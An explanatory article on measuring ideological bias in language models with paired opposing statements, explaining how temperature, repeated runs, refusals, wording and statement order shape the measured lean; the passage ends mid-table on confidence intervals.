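# Measuring ideological bias in language models with paired opposing statements: temperature, repeated runs and refusals

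## How does a test with paired opposing statements work?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People ask them political questions, and since late 2022 researchers, journalists and companies have tried to measure whether the answers favour one political side.

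One way to measure a model's ideological bias is to show it two opposing political statements, labelled a and b, tell it to choose one, and repeat the question many times. The two statements are called a *statement pair*. The format is a *forced choice* because the prompt (the text that goes into the model) asks for one of the given options and discourages explanation or abstention. The result is a *lean*, the share of the model's usable answers that favour one named side.

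Say a tester gives a model the same pair of opposing statements about the size of government 100 times. Ten of the runs produce *non-answers*, meaning the model refuses, passes, argues both sides without picking one, or returns something unreadable. The other 90 produce usable answers, so the *answer rate* is 90%. If the model picks the statement in favour of bigger government in 72 of those 90, its lean is 72/90, or 80%, towards bigger government.

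The method is appealing largely because a short script can count the model's letter answers, so nobody has to read long replies and judge their slant. But the final percentage also depends on settings unrelated to politics, such as how much randomness the tester allows and which statement comes first.

### How a model arrives at a letter

Language models process text as tokens, which *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) defines as units of text that can be whole words or parts of words. The software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model then computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. This number, called a *logit*, is a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. Logits can be negative, and the differences between them matter more than their individual values.

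To get from logits to probabilities, the software raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

probability of a token = *e*^(its logit) ÷ the sum of *e*^(logit) over all tokens

Every probability then lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. Suppose a model has just read a statement pair, and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next:

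| Next token | Logit | *e* to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 7.39 | 70.5% |
| b | 1.0 | 2.72 | 25.9% |
| pass | −1.0 | 0.37 | 3.5% |

Now the software has to pick one. In *sampling*, it draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the token after that, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. This is why the same model can answer "a" to a question now and "b" a minute later, although nothing about the model has changed. (A setting called *temperature* makes the probabilities sharper or more even before the draw. At 1.0 they stay as they are in the table.)

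The 70.5% in the first row is a *choice probability*, the chance that a model gives a certain answer to a certain prompt at a certain temperature. A *run* is one submission of one prompt to one model in a fresh conversation, so that the model's earlier answers are not part of the text it continues. A hundred runs of the example would yield about 71 a's, 26 b's and three or four passes. Without the passes, the lean is about 73% for statement a. A single run would most likely yield a, and would not show that b had about a one-in-four chance.

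Many current models can write out their reasoning before giving a letter. When a model writes anything first, the letter depends on the text that was sampled, so no single row of logits contains the choice probability.

### Open and closed models

Anyone who can run a model on their own computer can read the answer probabilities directly instead of counting answers. This requires an *open-weight* model, whose developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers set by training. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) weights the answer options by their probabilities at temperature 1 in its main results. Open weights also make a test repeatable, because researchers can fix the exact version and settings of each model and run everything again. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) used open-weight models for this reason.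 It replayed 39,820 choices between policies, 20 from each of 1,991 people in Chile, with nine models at three temperatures.

Most of the best-known models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights on its own servers and outsiders reach the model through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A request includes the model's name, the text and settings such as the temperature. The text usually starts with a *system prompt*, which gives standing instructions about the model's role and the form of its answers, followed by the user's message. In a chat app the company writes the system prompt, which users normally do not see, but over an API the tester writes it. A model can therefore behave differently in the two settings even when given the same question.

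The API returns text. Some companies have also returned the probabilities of a few leading tokens, but a tester who wants to compare models from several companies can't rely on that. The companies don't share the logits, the full list of probabilities or the model's internal workings. So the tester has to send the same prompt many times and count the answers to estimate how likely each one is. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron, Falk and colleagues sampled 30 responses to every prompt. They designed their method to need only the responses so that it would work on both open and closed models.

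### Where the format comes from

The first tests of political bias in language models used questionnaires written for people. The most popular has been the Political Compass Test, a website that went online in 2001. As Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) describe in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, it consists of 62 propositions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

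The other main source is voting aids, websites where voters respond to policy statements and see which party's answers are closest to their own. They are well established in Germany and the Netherlands.

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, the researcher David Rozado gave it four political quizzes. All four placed it on the left, as he reported in Reason's *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, although ChatGPT described itself as neutral when he asked it directly. He then gave it fifteen tests in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), and fourteen gave a left-leaning result. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT refused to answer some questions in one of them, the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz, so for that quiz Rozado used results from a December version that had answered every question.

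Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, used 630 statements from the Political Compass and two voting aids, the German Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer. They told ChatGPT to respond only with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". On the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, its answers matched those of the Greens best, at 72.4%, and those of the party that they label the Nationalists least, at 38.2%. When they submitted the same prompts again, the figure for the Greens fell to 65.8%, which was still the highest of any party. Only the random sampling of its answers differed between the two runs. ChatGPT also tended to ignore the instruction to answer in one word, and its replies averaged 81 words.

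Testers responded to that habit by pushing harder. Rozado often added "please choose one of the following" to his questions. Röttger and colleagues found twelve studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test, and ten of them used a prompt of this kind to make the model pick exactly one option. Without one, many models give no answer that can be counted. When Röttger and colleagues submitted all 62 propositions with the four options but no instruction to pick, four of their ten models, three of them versions of GPT, gave no valid answers. They then tried increasingly forceful instructions, up to a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. Two versions of GPT-3.5 then gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, while two versions of GPT-4 barely changed. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, complied with the plain instructions but not with the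 ones that included threats. "Forced choice" therefore covers a range of pressures that affect models differently.

Questionnaires are still widely used. In January 2026, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues audited 26 models with the Political Compass and two similar inventories. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from October 2026, also uses the 62 Political Compass items. Each model answered each item with a single number, at temperature 0.5, with four runs in each of three languages.

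### What changes when there are two statements

Most items in these questionnaires contain one statement, and the respondent agrees or disagrees with it. Survey researchers have long distrusted that format because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends offering a choice between alternative statements instead. In an experiment with one of Pew's regular questions about values, the two formats gave very different results overall and a different pattern of answers across levels of education.

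Pew Research Center's political typology quiz, which ChatGPT partly refused, is an earlier test, written for people, that uses similar pairs of statements. One question in the 2021 version, *Where do you fit in the political typology?*, begins "If you had to choose" and offers the options "A smaller government providing fewer services" and "A bigger government providing more services". People who pick the bigger government then get a second question on whether to expand services modestly or greatly.

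Language models apparently don't acquiesce as people do, but they have another bias that does similar damage. They say "yes" to an answer less often than they pick it from two options. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) turned questions with two possible answers ("Valid" or "Void", for example) into yes/no questions about the first answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was given 3,394 English items in both forms. It picked the first answer 2,129 times (63%) in the two-option form, but said "yes" 1,249 times (37%) in the yes/no form, where "yes" meant the same thing. All five models Braun tested showed a shift in this direction in English.

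This was a bias towards the word "no", whatever it meant, rather than a tendency to disagree, which would be the reverse of the human tendency to agree. Braun asked the models whether they *disagreed* with the first answer, so that "no" now meant accepting it. Four of the five still said "no" more often than they had picked the second answer in the two-option form. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and all the texts came from legal documents, so the numbers can't be applied directly to politics. Still, a bias of that size in an English agree/disagree test could easily be mistaken for a political view.

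In a paired test, the respondent chooses between two opposing statements instead of answering "yes" or "no" to one. The pair also makes a rejection more informative, because it states the alternative. When a test presents only "The rich are too highly taxed", a respondent who disagrees may think that taxes on the rich are about right or far too low, and the test records the same answer for both.

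Two statements seldom cover every possible view on a subject, and someone may accept both or neither. In defending its quiz's format, Pew Research Center acknowledges that some respondents feel lumped in with people whose views are much more extreme than theirs. Pew says it only measures which way people lean and doesn't assume they fully agree with the statement they choose, so it asks, "Which comes closer to your view, even if neither is exactly right?" That seems a fair reply for a survey of thousands of people, whose combined answers show which way the public leans. But a model is a single respondent, and it may give the same answer whether it leans slightly or holds a firm conviction.

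The layout of the statements can also distort the results, because one has to come first and one has to carry the label "a". A model may favour a particular place in the order or a particular label, whatever the statements contain. Agree/disagree items have a similar problem with the order of their answer options.

A tester can also submit opposing statements separately. Ceron and colleagues did this by writing a semantic opposite for every statement in their collection, changing as few words as possible. A model that agrees with a statement should disagree with its opposite. If it agrees with both, the tester knows that the wording is determining its answers. Showing the statements side by side doesn't allow this check, because the model sees both at once and can pick only one, but it requires half as many prompts.

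Someone then has to decide which side each statement belongs to. With voting aids, the parties have done this themselves by answering the same statements as the model. This is one reason Ceron and colleagues preferred voting aids to the Political Compass, whose designers decide what counts as left or right. In a test with home-made pairs, the tester decides.

### The Anomify test

A test from autumn 2025 uses this method in nearly pure form. The company Anomify published it on its own website as *We tested 20 LLMs for ideological bias, revealing distinct alignments* (an LLM is a large language model).

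The firm Anomify wrote 24 statement pairs, three for each of eight political dimensions, such as progressive to conservative and regulatory to libertarian. It submitted every pair 100 times to each of about 20 models at temperature 1.0, for a total of nearly 50,000 requests. The models ranged from commercial systems such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to SmolLM2, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion weights that is small enough to run on a laptop.

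In each run, the model received a system prompt with the rules, followed by two statements labelled a and b. It could reply "a", "b" or "pass". The system prompt told it to pick the option that was "more factually accurate and logically supported", to always prefer "a" or "b", and to pass only in extremely rare cases. It also told the model not to "hedge or state that both may be true", and prohibited explanations, probabilities and qualifiers. The script recorded the reply, and the next run started without any context from the previous one.

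A hundred runs is a lot for this kind of testing. In a 2025 study, Rozado gave each of three questionnaires to each model ten times. Röttger and colleagues judged that six of the twelve earlier studies in their review had very likely submitted every prompt once, with the randomness left on. With a hundred runs, Anomify's data can show when a model's answers to a pair are split, which a single pass through a questionnaire cannot.

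Given a choice between elites and ordinary people, Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT models mostly chose the elites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose ordinary people in every run.

A unanimous result over 100 runs suggests that the model gives one answer a much higher probability than the other, at least for that wording and that order of statements. Suppose a model answers with a single letter, and the logit of one letter is 5 points above the logit of the other. The leading letter then has a probability of 99.3%, but about half of all batches of 100 runs would still contain at least one stray answer. Because the result comes from one prompt, it doesn't show that the model strongly favors ordinary people more generally.

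On abortion, several models never answered "a" or "b", despite the instruction that passing should be extremely rare. Their lean on the subject is undefined, not 50%, because it is calculated as a share of usable answers and they gave none. Anyone who charts these models with the others has to decide how to handle the missing values, and that choice changes the chart.

Readers discussed the test on the forum Hacker News in October 2025, in a thread that the site frontpage reproduces. One reported from the results table that every model except SmolLM2 came out mostly regulatory, and that every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of xAI's Grok 4 came out mostly progressive. Another thought the labels were wrong, because most of the models had sided with NATO, border restrictions and the British monarchy, which looked conservative or neoliberal rather than progressive. Both readers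 were looking at the same letters, but they differed over what Anomify had decided the letters stood for.

Anomify's results are also out of date, because people now use newer models. By mid-2026 the company Vetto was running its own neutrality test, with long simulated conversations, on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, all successors to the models in Anomify's table. Anomify also published its study on its own site, without the review a journal article would go through. The study still works as an example of the method, since the same questions would arise if someone ran the design on current models.

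### Design choices open to question

The wording of the instruction is the most conspicuous of these choices. Pew asks respondents which statement comes closer to their view, while Anomify asked models which was better supported by fact and logic. These questions may be nearly equivalent for a pair about whether a policy has worked. But it is unclear what factual accuracy would settle about abortion or the standing of elites, and a model that picks "a" on those pairs has answered a different question from a survey respondent who picks "a". The wording also seems to affect results. A Hacker News reader reran the test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a slightly different system prompt and got different results, especially on the progressive and conservative pairs. The comment is anonymous and includes no data, so it is weak evidence, but it concerns one of the two models that had stood out as conservative.

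The order of the statements appears to have been fixed, with the same statement as "a" in all 100 runs. If so, a model that tends to pick whatever comes first, or whatever is labelled "a", would keep favoring the same statement, and the repetition would make the result look like stronger evidence of political bias than it is. A reader in the thread on frontpage suggested randomizing the two labels for this reason. Pew Research Center randomizes the order of many answer options in its surveys of people, and notes that this doesn't remove the effect of order but spreads it evenly over the options.

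Each dimension has three pairs, so if a model answers each pair the same way every time, its lean on a dimension can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If a new version of the model switches its answer on one pair, its lean moves by a third of the scale. If the model declines to answer one pair, each remaining pair is worth half the scale, and if it declines two, its lean depends entirely on the third. Another Hacker News reader made the same point about the jumps between successive versions of a model in Anomify's table. The nearly 50,000 requests don't solve this problem, because they repeat the same 24 questions.

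## How does the temperature setting change the result?

Anomify ran its test at temperature 1.0. Other testers have used 0, 0.5 or 0.7, or have left each model at its provider's default. Lowering the temperature can turn a slight preference into a unanimous one, and frequent refusals into constant ones, without any change in the model.

### The arithmetic

Temperature comes in between the logits and the probabilities. The software divides every logit by the temperature *T* before it applies the exponential:

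pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, exp(x) means *e* to the power of x, and Σ sums over all tokens. Dividing by a temperature of 1 changes nothing. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits, which makes the most likely token even more likely, and a higher temperature narrows them. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software skips the formula and always takes the token with the highest logit, a method called *greedy decoding*.

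When a model chooses between two statements, a and b, the odds of statement a are its probability divided by that of statement b. Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises those odds to the power of 1/T. For example, if a model answers with a single letter and picks statement a with a probability of 0.60 at temperature 1, the odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 1.5², or 2.25, and the model picks statement a in 2.25/3.25 of its runs, which is 69%.

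| Temperature | Odds of a against b | Share of runs in which the model picks a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.59 | 88% |
| 0 | no odds (a always wins) | 100% |

So one tester can report that a model is close to even, while another reports that the same model takes one side every time. At temperature 0, preferences of 51% and 99% would both look like 100%. Strong preferences change much less with temperature. A model with a 5-point gap between the logits picks the leading letter 99.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 92% of the time at temperature 2.

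If the model can also pass, it might pick a with a probability of 0.35, b with 0.25 and "pass" with 0.40 at temperature 1.

| Temperature | a | b | Pass | Answer rate | Lean towards a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 29% | 37% | 63% | 54% |
| 1 | 35% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 18% | 46% | 54% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 6% | 62% | 38% | 84% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | undefined |

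As the temperature falls, the lean rises towards 100%, but the model answers less and less often. At temperature 0 it passes every time, leaving no answers from which to calculate a lean. A model that is less likely to pass can end up doing the opposite. With probabilities of 0.45 for a, 0.35 for b and 0.20 for "pass", it always picks a at temperature 0. Both models sometimes pass at temperature 1, but at 0 the first appears to refuse the topic entirely and the second appears strongly biased.

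Changing the temperature can even reverse a model's measured lean over several pairs. For example, on a dimension with three pairs, as in Anomify's test, a model might pick the progressive statement with a probability of 0.95 on one pair and 0.45 on each of the other two. At temperature 1, its progressive share is the average of those probabilities, 62%. At temperature 0, it always picks the more probable statement, so its progressive share is one pair out of three, or 33%.

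Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) found the same sharpening in *B-score* when they told GPT-4o to choose randomly between Trump and Biden, using 1,000 separate queries at each of three temperatures. At temperature 0 the model picked Biden almost every time, and at 1.5 it still picked him more than half the time. When they asked for a random digit, it gave 7 in every run at temperature 0 and in roughly 40% of runs at 1.5, compared with the 10% expected from an even draw. A request for a random pick doesn't measure political opinion, but these results show that a high temperature weakens a preference without removing it.

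In their main experiments, Vo and colleagues left every model at the default temperature of the service they used, which was 0.3 for Cohere's Command R models, 0.6 for Llama 3.1, 0.7 for the GPT-4o models and 1.0 for Gemini 1.5. This choice is common and understandable, but it makes the models hard to compare. By the formula, four models that all prefer a with a probability of 0.60 at temperature 1 would pick it 79%, 66%, 64% and 60% of the time at those four defaults. A chart of the results would show different levels of bias, although the models have the same preference at the same temperature.

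Many services also drop unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The model in the table of logits has probabilities of 70.5% for a, 25.9% for b and 3.5% for "pass". A top-p of 0.8 keeps only a and b, so "pass" never appears in the results, and a top-p of 0.7 keeps only a. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) warns that bias scores based on token probabilities usually change with the temperature and with cut-offs like these. Its experiments use a temperature of 1 for all models and the ten most likely tokens.

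### Where the uncertainty goes at low temperature

Testers often choose temperature 0 because the same prompt then gives the same answer, or nearly so, and the results look steady. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Luka Debevc, Nishan Chatterjee and three colleagues examined how much of that steadiness is real.

The researchers gave the Political Compass test to four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion weights, and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 4 to 32 billion. For each model they drew 300 prompt configurations, which varied the language (14 of them), the introduction, the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the order of the parts, among other things. Because there are 134,400 possible combinations when the prompt also assigns the model a political role, they used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a small sample evenly over the values of each factor.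 They repeated this for the plain model and for five roles, one for each corner of the compass and one centrist, and at three levels of numerical precision. Each set of 300 configurations required 18,600 readings, because every configuration went through all 62 propositions.

In this part of the study, the researchers did not sample answers. They ran the model once over each prompt, read the logits of the four permitted labels, and converted these into probabilities that add up to 1. This removes random variation from sampling. It also removes refusals, because the calculation excludes any probability the model gave to other tokens.

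To turn the probabilities into compass scores, the researchers had to estimate the website's secret scoring rule. They submitted 372 randomly completed questionnaires and fitted a formula to the resulting scores. On 50 held-out questionnaires, the formula was off by about 0.003 points on a scale from −10 to +10. With this formula and a model's logits, one can calculate the average score and its spread at any temperature.

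They then split the scatter in two, using a standard identity from statistics, the law of total variance:

Var[C] = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

C is the score on one axis, s is a prompt configuration, E is an average and Var is a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The term E[Var(C | s)], called the *response entropy*, measures how much the score would vary if the model answered the same prompt many times, averaged over all prompts. The term Var(E[C | s]), called the *prompt sensitivity*, measures how much the average score varies from one prompt to another.

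A hypothetical example shows how temperature affects this split. Each response to one statement pair scores 1 if the model picks a and 0 if it picks b. The model picks a with probability 0.60 under half of the possible wordings and 0.40 under the other half.

| Temperature | Response entropy | Prompt sensitivity | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.213 | 0.037 | 0.25 |
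| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

At temperature 1, almost all of the variance is within prompts, because the model gives each answer about half the time whatever the wording. At temperature 0, each wording produces the same answer every time, a for half of the wordings and b for the other half. The total variance is unchanged, but it is now all between prompts. A tester who used a single wording at temperature 0 would see perfect consistency and could not tell that another wording gives the opposite answer just as consistently.

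This doesn't have to happen. If every wording gave one answer a probability of 0.60, the total variance would fall from 0.24 at temperature 1 to zero at temperature 0, and the answers really would be steadier, though the lean would be exaggerated. Only an experiment can show which of the two cases a model resembles.

In the four largest models, total volatility stayed roughly flat as the temperature varied from 0 to 2. Total volatility combines response entropy with the prompt sensitivity that known factors don't explain. As the temperature fell, response entropy shrank and prompt sensitivity grew, so greedy decoding (temperature 0) made the models look more stable than they were. The calculation left out the smaller models, whose scores stayed near the centre of the political compass at every temperature.

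The Gemma curves were fairly flat, though, so changing the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference, while the Qwen curves were much steeper. Greedy decoding raised Qwen's prompt sensitivity on the social axis so much that it exceeded its sensitivity on the economic axis, the reverse of the order at temperature 1. Gemma probably changed less because its training had already made it very confident in its answers. If a model already gives one option a 99% probability, lowering the temperature can barely change its output.

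This difference complicates comparisons between models even when they all run at the same temperature. If one model's logits are twice as far apart as another's, then at temperature 1 it behaves like the other model at 0.5. The first would pick a 69% of the time and the second 60%, and a tester might report that the first is more biased when it may only be more confident on all topics, including politics.

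*Navigating the digital spectrum* recommends a temperature of 1, partly on the grounds that this maximises the ideological signal, the distance between the scores of the different political roles. But in its own curves the signal falls steadily as the temperature rises, so it is largest at 0. A larger signal isn't necessarily better, because greedy decoding (temperature 0) counts a weak preference as much as a strong one, which pushes the roles' scores apart. The better argument for 1 is that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and doesn't inflate the effect of wording.

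A tester can also avoid the effect of temperature by counting only the most probable option, because temperature never changes which option that is. For each proposition, Debevc, Chatterjee and their colleagues checked whether the model's most probable answer pointed in the left-libertarian direction. A model whose answers don't depend on the content would score 50%. The largest Gemma model scored 71% on the economic axis and 70% on the social one, and the smallest scored 50% on both. But this method treats a preference of 51% like one of 99%, as greedy decoding does.

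### Why other studies find almost no effect

Some studies have found hardly any difference when they changed the temperature. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four small open-weight models, using ten prompt wordings and eight combinations of technical settings, including two temperatures. For each factor they calculated an F-statistic, which compares the differences between group averages with the variation within groups. Chance alone produces values around 1. The values for temperature ranged from about 0.001 to 0.53 and none was significant, while those for prompt wording on the economic axis ranged from 3.4 to 102 and were all significant.

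This is good evidence that temperature moved the average score much less than wording did, but it is weaker evidence about whether temperature affects individual answers. Each temperature group contained all ten wordings, so the variation caused by wording could hide an effect of temperature. Kamal and colleagues also assumed that the settings and the prompts don't interact, but the Qwen curves show such an interaction.

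In their results for 8 Values, a similar political quiz, the F-statistic for temperature was around 10⁻³⁰ for two of the models, Falcon and Mistral. This means that each model's average scores at the two temperatures were identical, which would hardly ever happen with random sampling. The temperature setting may not have taken effect in those runs, in which case they can't show that changing it is harmless.

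The strongest evidence that temperature has a small effect comes from a study in which models wrote passages instead of picking letters. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour of something (environmental policies, for example), ten against it, and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier to separate the passages for from the passages against. They then used the classifier to place the ten neutral passages between the two sides, and called their average position the "neutral point". Because the model wrote both sides, nobody had to decide what counts as left or right. The language of the prompt accounted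 for about five times as much of the systematic variation in the neutral point as the choice of model did.

Those passages came from runs at temperature 0.7. Amayuelas and colleagues had five of the models write all the neutral passages again at temperature 0. They averaged each set by language and topic, and the correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.967, where 1 would mean the same pattern. For individual combinations of model, language and topic, the correlation was 0.878. Language accounted for 70.4% of the systematic variance at temperature 0 and 70.9% at 0.7.

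These results are compatible with the Gemma and Qwen curves, mostly because they are averages over many prompts. In the earlier example, half of the wordings favour a by 60 to 40 and half favour b by the same margin. The model's average over all the wordings is 50% at every temperature, so anyone who saw only the average would conclude that temperature doesn't matter. But the result for any single wording goes from nearly even to unanimous as the temperature falls. Each point in the grid rests on 50 neutral passages, ten from each of five models, and each model's ten passages came from ten different prompts. Agreement between temperatures was lower for the single combinations, which rest on ten passages each, and it would probably be lower still for a single prompt.

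The study also supports the claim that greedy decoding doesn't remove uncertainty about wording. Differences between passages within the same combination made up 87.3% of the total variance at temperature 0.7 and 86.8% at temperature 0. If random token sampling had caused these differences, they should have shrunk a great deal at temperature 0.

The high correlations may also not carry over from passages to paired statements because a passage's slant builds up over hundreds of words and can shift slightly, whereas a model answering with a letter must choose one side.

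*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ran a test closer to the paired format, in which Llama-3.3-70B chose between two countries at a time. The experiment covered all 105 pairs of 15 countries, across six traits and five contexts in which someone might use the model. At temperatures from 0 to 0.8, the overall rankings of the countries were almost the same as at 1.0, with rank correlations of at least 0.976. On average, a country moved by about half a place or less.

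However, a ranking can stay the same while the percentages behind it change. If a model prefers one country to another in 60% of runs at temperature 1, it will prefer the same country in 69% of runs at 0.5. A lean is measured as a percentage, so temperature can change it even when the ranking holds. The same experiment also compared the contexts with one another. At temperature 1.0, 22 of 60 comparisons showed a significant difference, and at the lower temperatures between 25 and 31 did. This increase is modest but in the direction one would expect if low temperatures magnify the effect of the prompt.

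Temperature also seems to matter less when the model writes its preferences as numbers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) had nine open-weight models assign probabilities to options such as travel destinations. The main patterns held at other temperatures and under greedy decoding. When a model writes "60%", the uncertainty is already in the text, so the tester doesn't need random draws to reveal it. However, the 60% may not match how often the model would pick that option, and results about airports and restaurants don't directly show how models respond to political statements.

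Averaging over many wordings makes a test's result somewhat less dependent on the choice of temperature, but a test like Anomify's, which uses one wording for each pair, doesn't have this protection.

### When a model reasons before it answers

The formula applies to one token at a time, so it can convert a choice probability from one temperature to another only when the reply is a single letter. If the model reasons first, temperature also affects every token of the reasoning.

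Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model starts its reasoning about a tax with fairness 55% of the time and with growth 45% of the time. It picks statement a 60% of the time after starting with fairness, and statement b 90% of the time after starting with growth. Overall, it picks statement a 37.5% of the time (0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.10), so it favours statement b. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), it always starts with fairness, the more probable opening, and then always picks statement a, which reverses the result.

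Temperatures in between don't follow the formula either. At a temperature of 0.5, applying the formula to the overall 37.5% gives 26%, but the correct calculation, which sharpens the opening and the choice separately, gives 42%. Real reasoning can run to thousands of tokens with many such forks, so testers can't work out the effect of temperature from the final percentages and have to run the model again at the other setting.

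Reading the logits reduces the effect of temperature but doesn't remove it. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used a model as a stand-in for shoppers and estimated how often it would choose Pampers at a given price, both by counting its choices and by reading the probabilities at the token where it made each choice. At temperature 1, the two methods gave nearly identical averages over 1,000 runs, but the counts were much noisier. Below 1, the counts overstated the more popular option, while the probabilities stayed close to its true share. Above 1, both methods drifted towards an even split, and the counts drifted further. The probabilities can drift because they depend on earlier tokens, which the model sampled at the higher temperature.

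Reasoning can also change the political result. *Navigating the digital spectrum* compares Qwen 3's answers with and without reasoning on matching English prompts. In both modes, the model wrote a reply before choosing an option. With reasoning, its economic score was 0.33 points further left on average. Its scores also varied less from prompt to prompt, especially on the social axis, where the typical spread was 56% of the spread without reasoning.

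Reasoning may not explain both changes, because the sampling settings also differed. The researchers followed the recommendations for each mode, using a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 with reasoning, and a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.80 without it. Recommended settings are close to what users get, but using them here means the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of sampling.

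### Randomness at temperature 0, and models with a fixed temperature

Temperature 0 should give the same reply every time, but over an API it often doesn't, partly because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process requests from many users together, and the grouping can affect that order. The resulting differences in the logits are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. With one-letter answers, this affects the pairs on which the model is most evenly split. In a long piece of reasoning, a single near-tie can change the rest of the text.

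The company may also run the same model on more than one system. In a check at temperature 0, Amayuelas and colleagues found from identifiers in the replies that one model was running on two backends, each nearly deterministic on its own. A tester who saw only the text might have mistaken the switching between them for indecision in the model.

Some models don't let the tester set the temperature. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it fixed the temperature at 1. Anthropic also didn't allow temperature changes in extended thinking, the reasoning mode it introduced in February 2025. Such rules differ between companies and model versions, and can depend on the mode. *Clash of Languages* requested a temperature of 0.7 from all 11 models and ran them without reasoning.

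A fixed temperature of 1 does little harm to a test that counts answers over many runs, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. However, a tester who wants to use the same temperature for every model may have to use 1. If a company fixes a different value or doesn't disclose it, the tester can't tell how much of a lopsided result comes from the model and how much from the setting.

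## What do repeated runs add, and how many are needed?

A single run gives only one draw from a model's possible answers. More runs give a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to choose each answer, but the estimate holds only for that exact prompt at that temperature.

### The margin of error for one prompt

Suppose a model picks a with probability p, and the tester collects n usable answers. The share of a's in those answers will differ from p by chance. The typical size of the difference is the *standard error*:

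standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The tester doesn't know p, so the observed share takes its place in the formula. In about 95% of such tests, the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. Testers therefore often report the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is a *95% confidence interval*. The margin is widest when the model is evenly split:

| Usable answers | Standard error at p = 0.5 | 95% margin |
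|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | ±49 points |
| 10 | 15.8 points | ±31 points |
| 100 | 5 points | ±10 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3 points |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many answers. Refusals widen it because n counts only usable answers. For example, if 72 of 90 usable answers lean the same way, the lean is 80%, give or take 8 points.

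The formula requires independent draws that all have the same probability. Repeated runs of one prompt fit this well, although the company could change the model partway through. Answers to different questions don't, because their probabilities can differ. Anomify ran 24 statement pairs 100 times each, which gives 2,400 answers per model. If a model always took the progressive side on 12 pairs and never on the other 12, the formula with n = 2,400 would give a progressive share of 50% with a margin of ±2 points.

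That margin is far too narrow for any claim about the model's politics beyond those 24 pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises averaging the runs for each question, then calculating the standard error from the spread of those averages. Doing so widens the margin in this example to about ±20 points.

### Unanimous and nearly unanimous results

The simple margin fails near 0% and 100%. If a model never picks b in 100 runs, the observed share is 0, so the standard error is also 0, which wrongly suggests that there is no uncertainty. A model that picks b 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of never picking it in 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so a result of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. By the same reasoning, a model that picks a in ten out of ten runs might still pick b about 26% of the time.

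A better choice is the *Wilson interval*. It contains every value of p for which the observed share would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that belongs to that value of p. For x answers of one kind out of n, with z = 1.96:

centre = (x + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²)

margin = z ÷ (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

In effect, the centre adds about two answers to each side before calculating the share, which pulls extreme results slightly towards 50%.

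| Result | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
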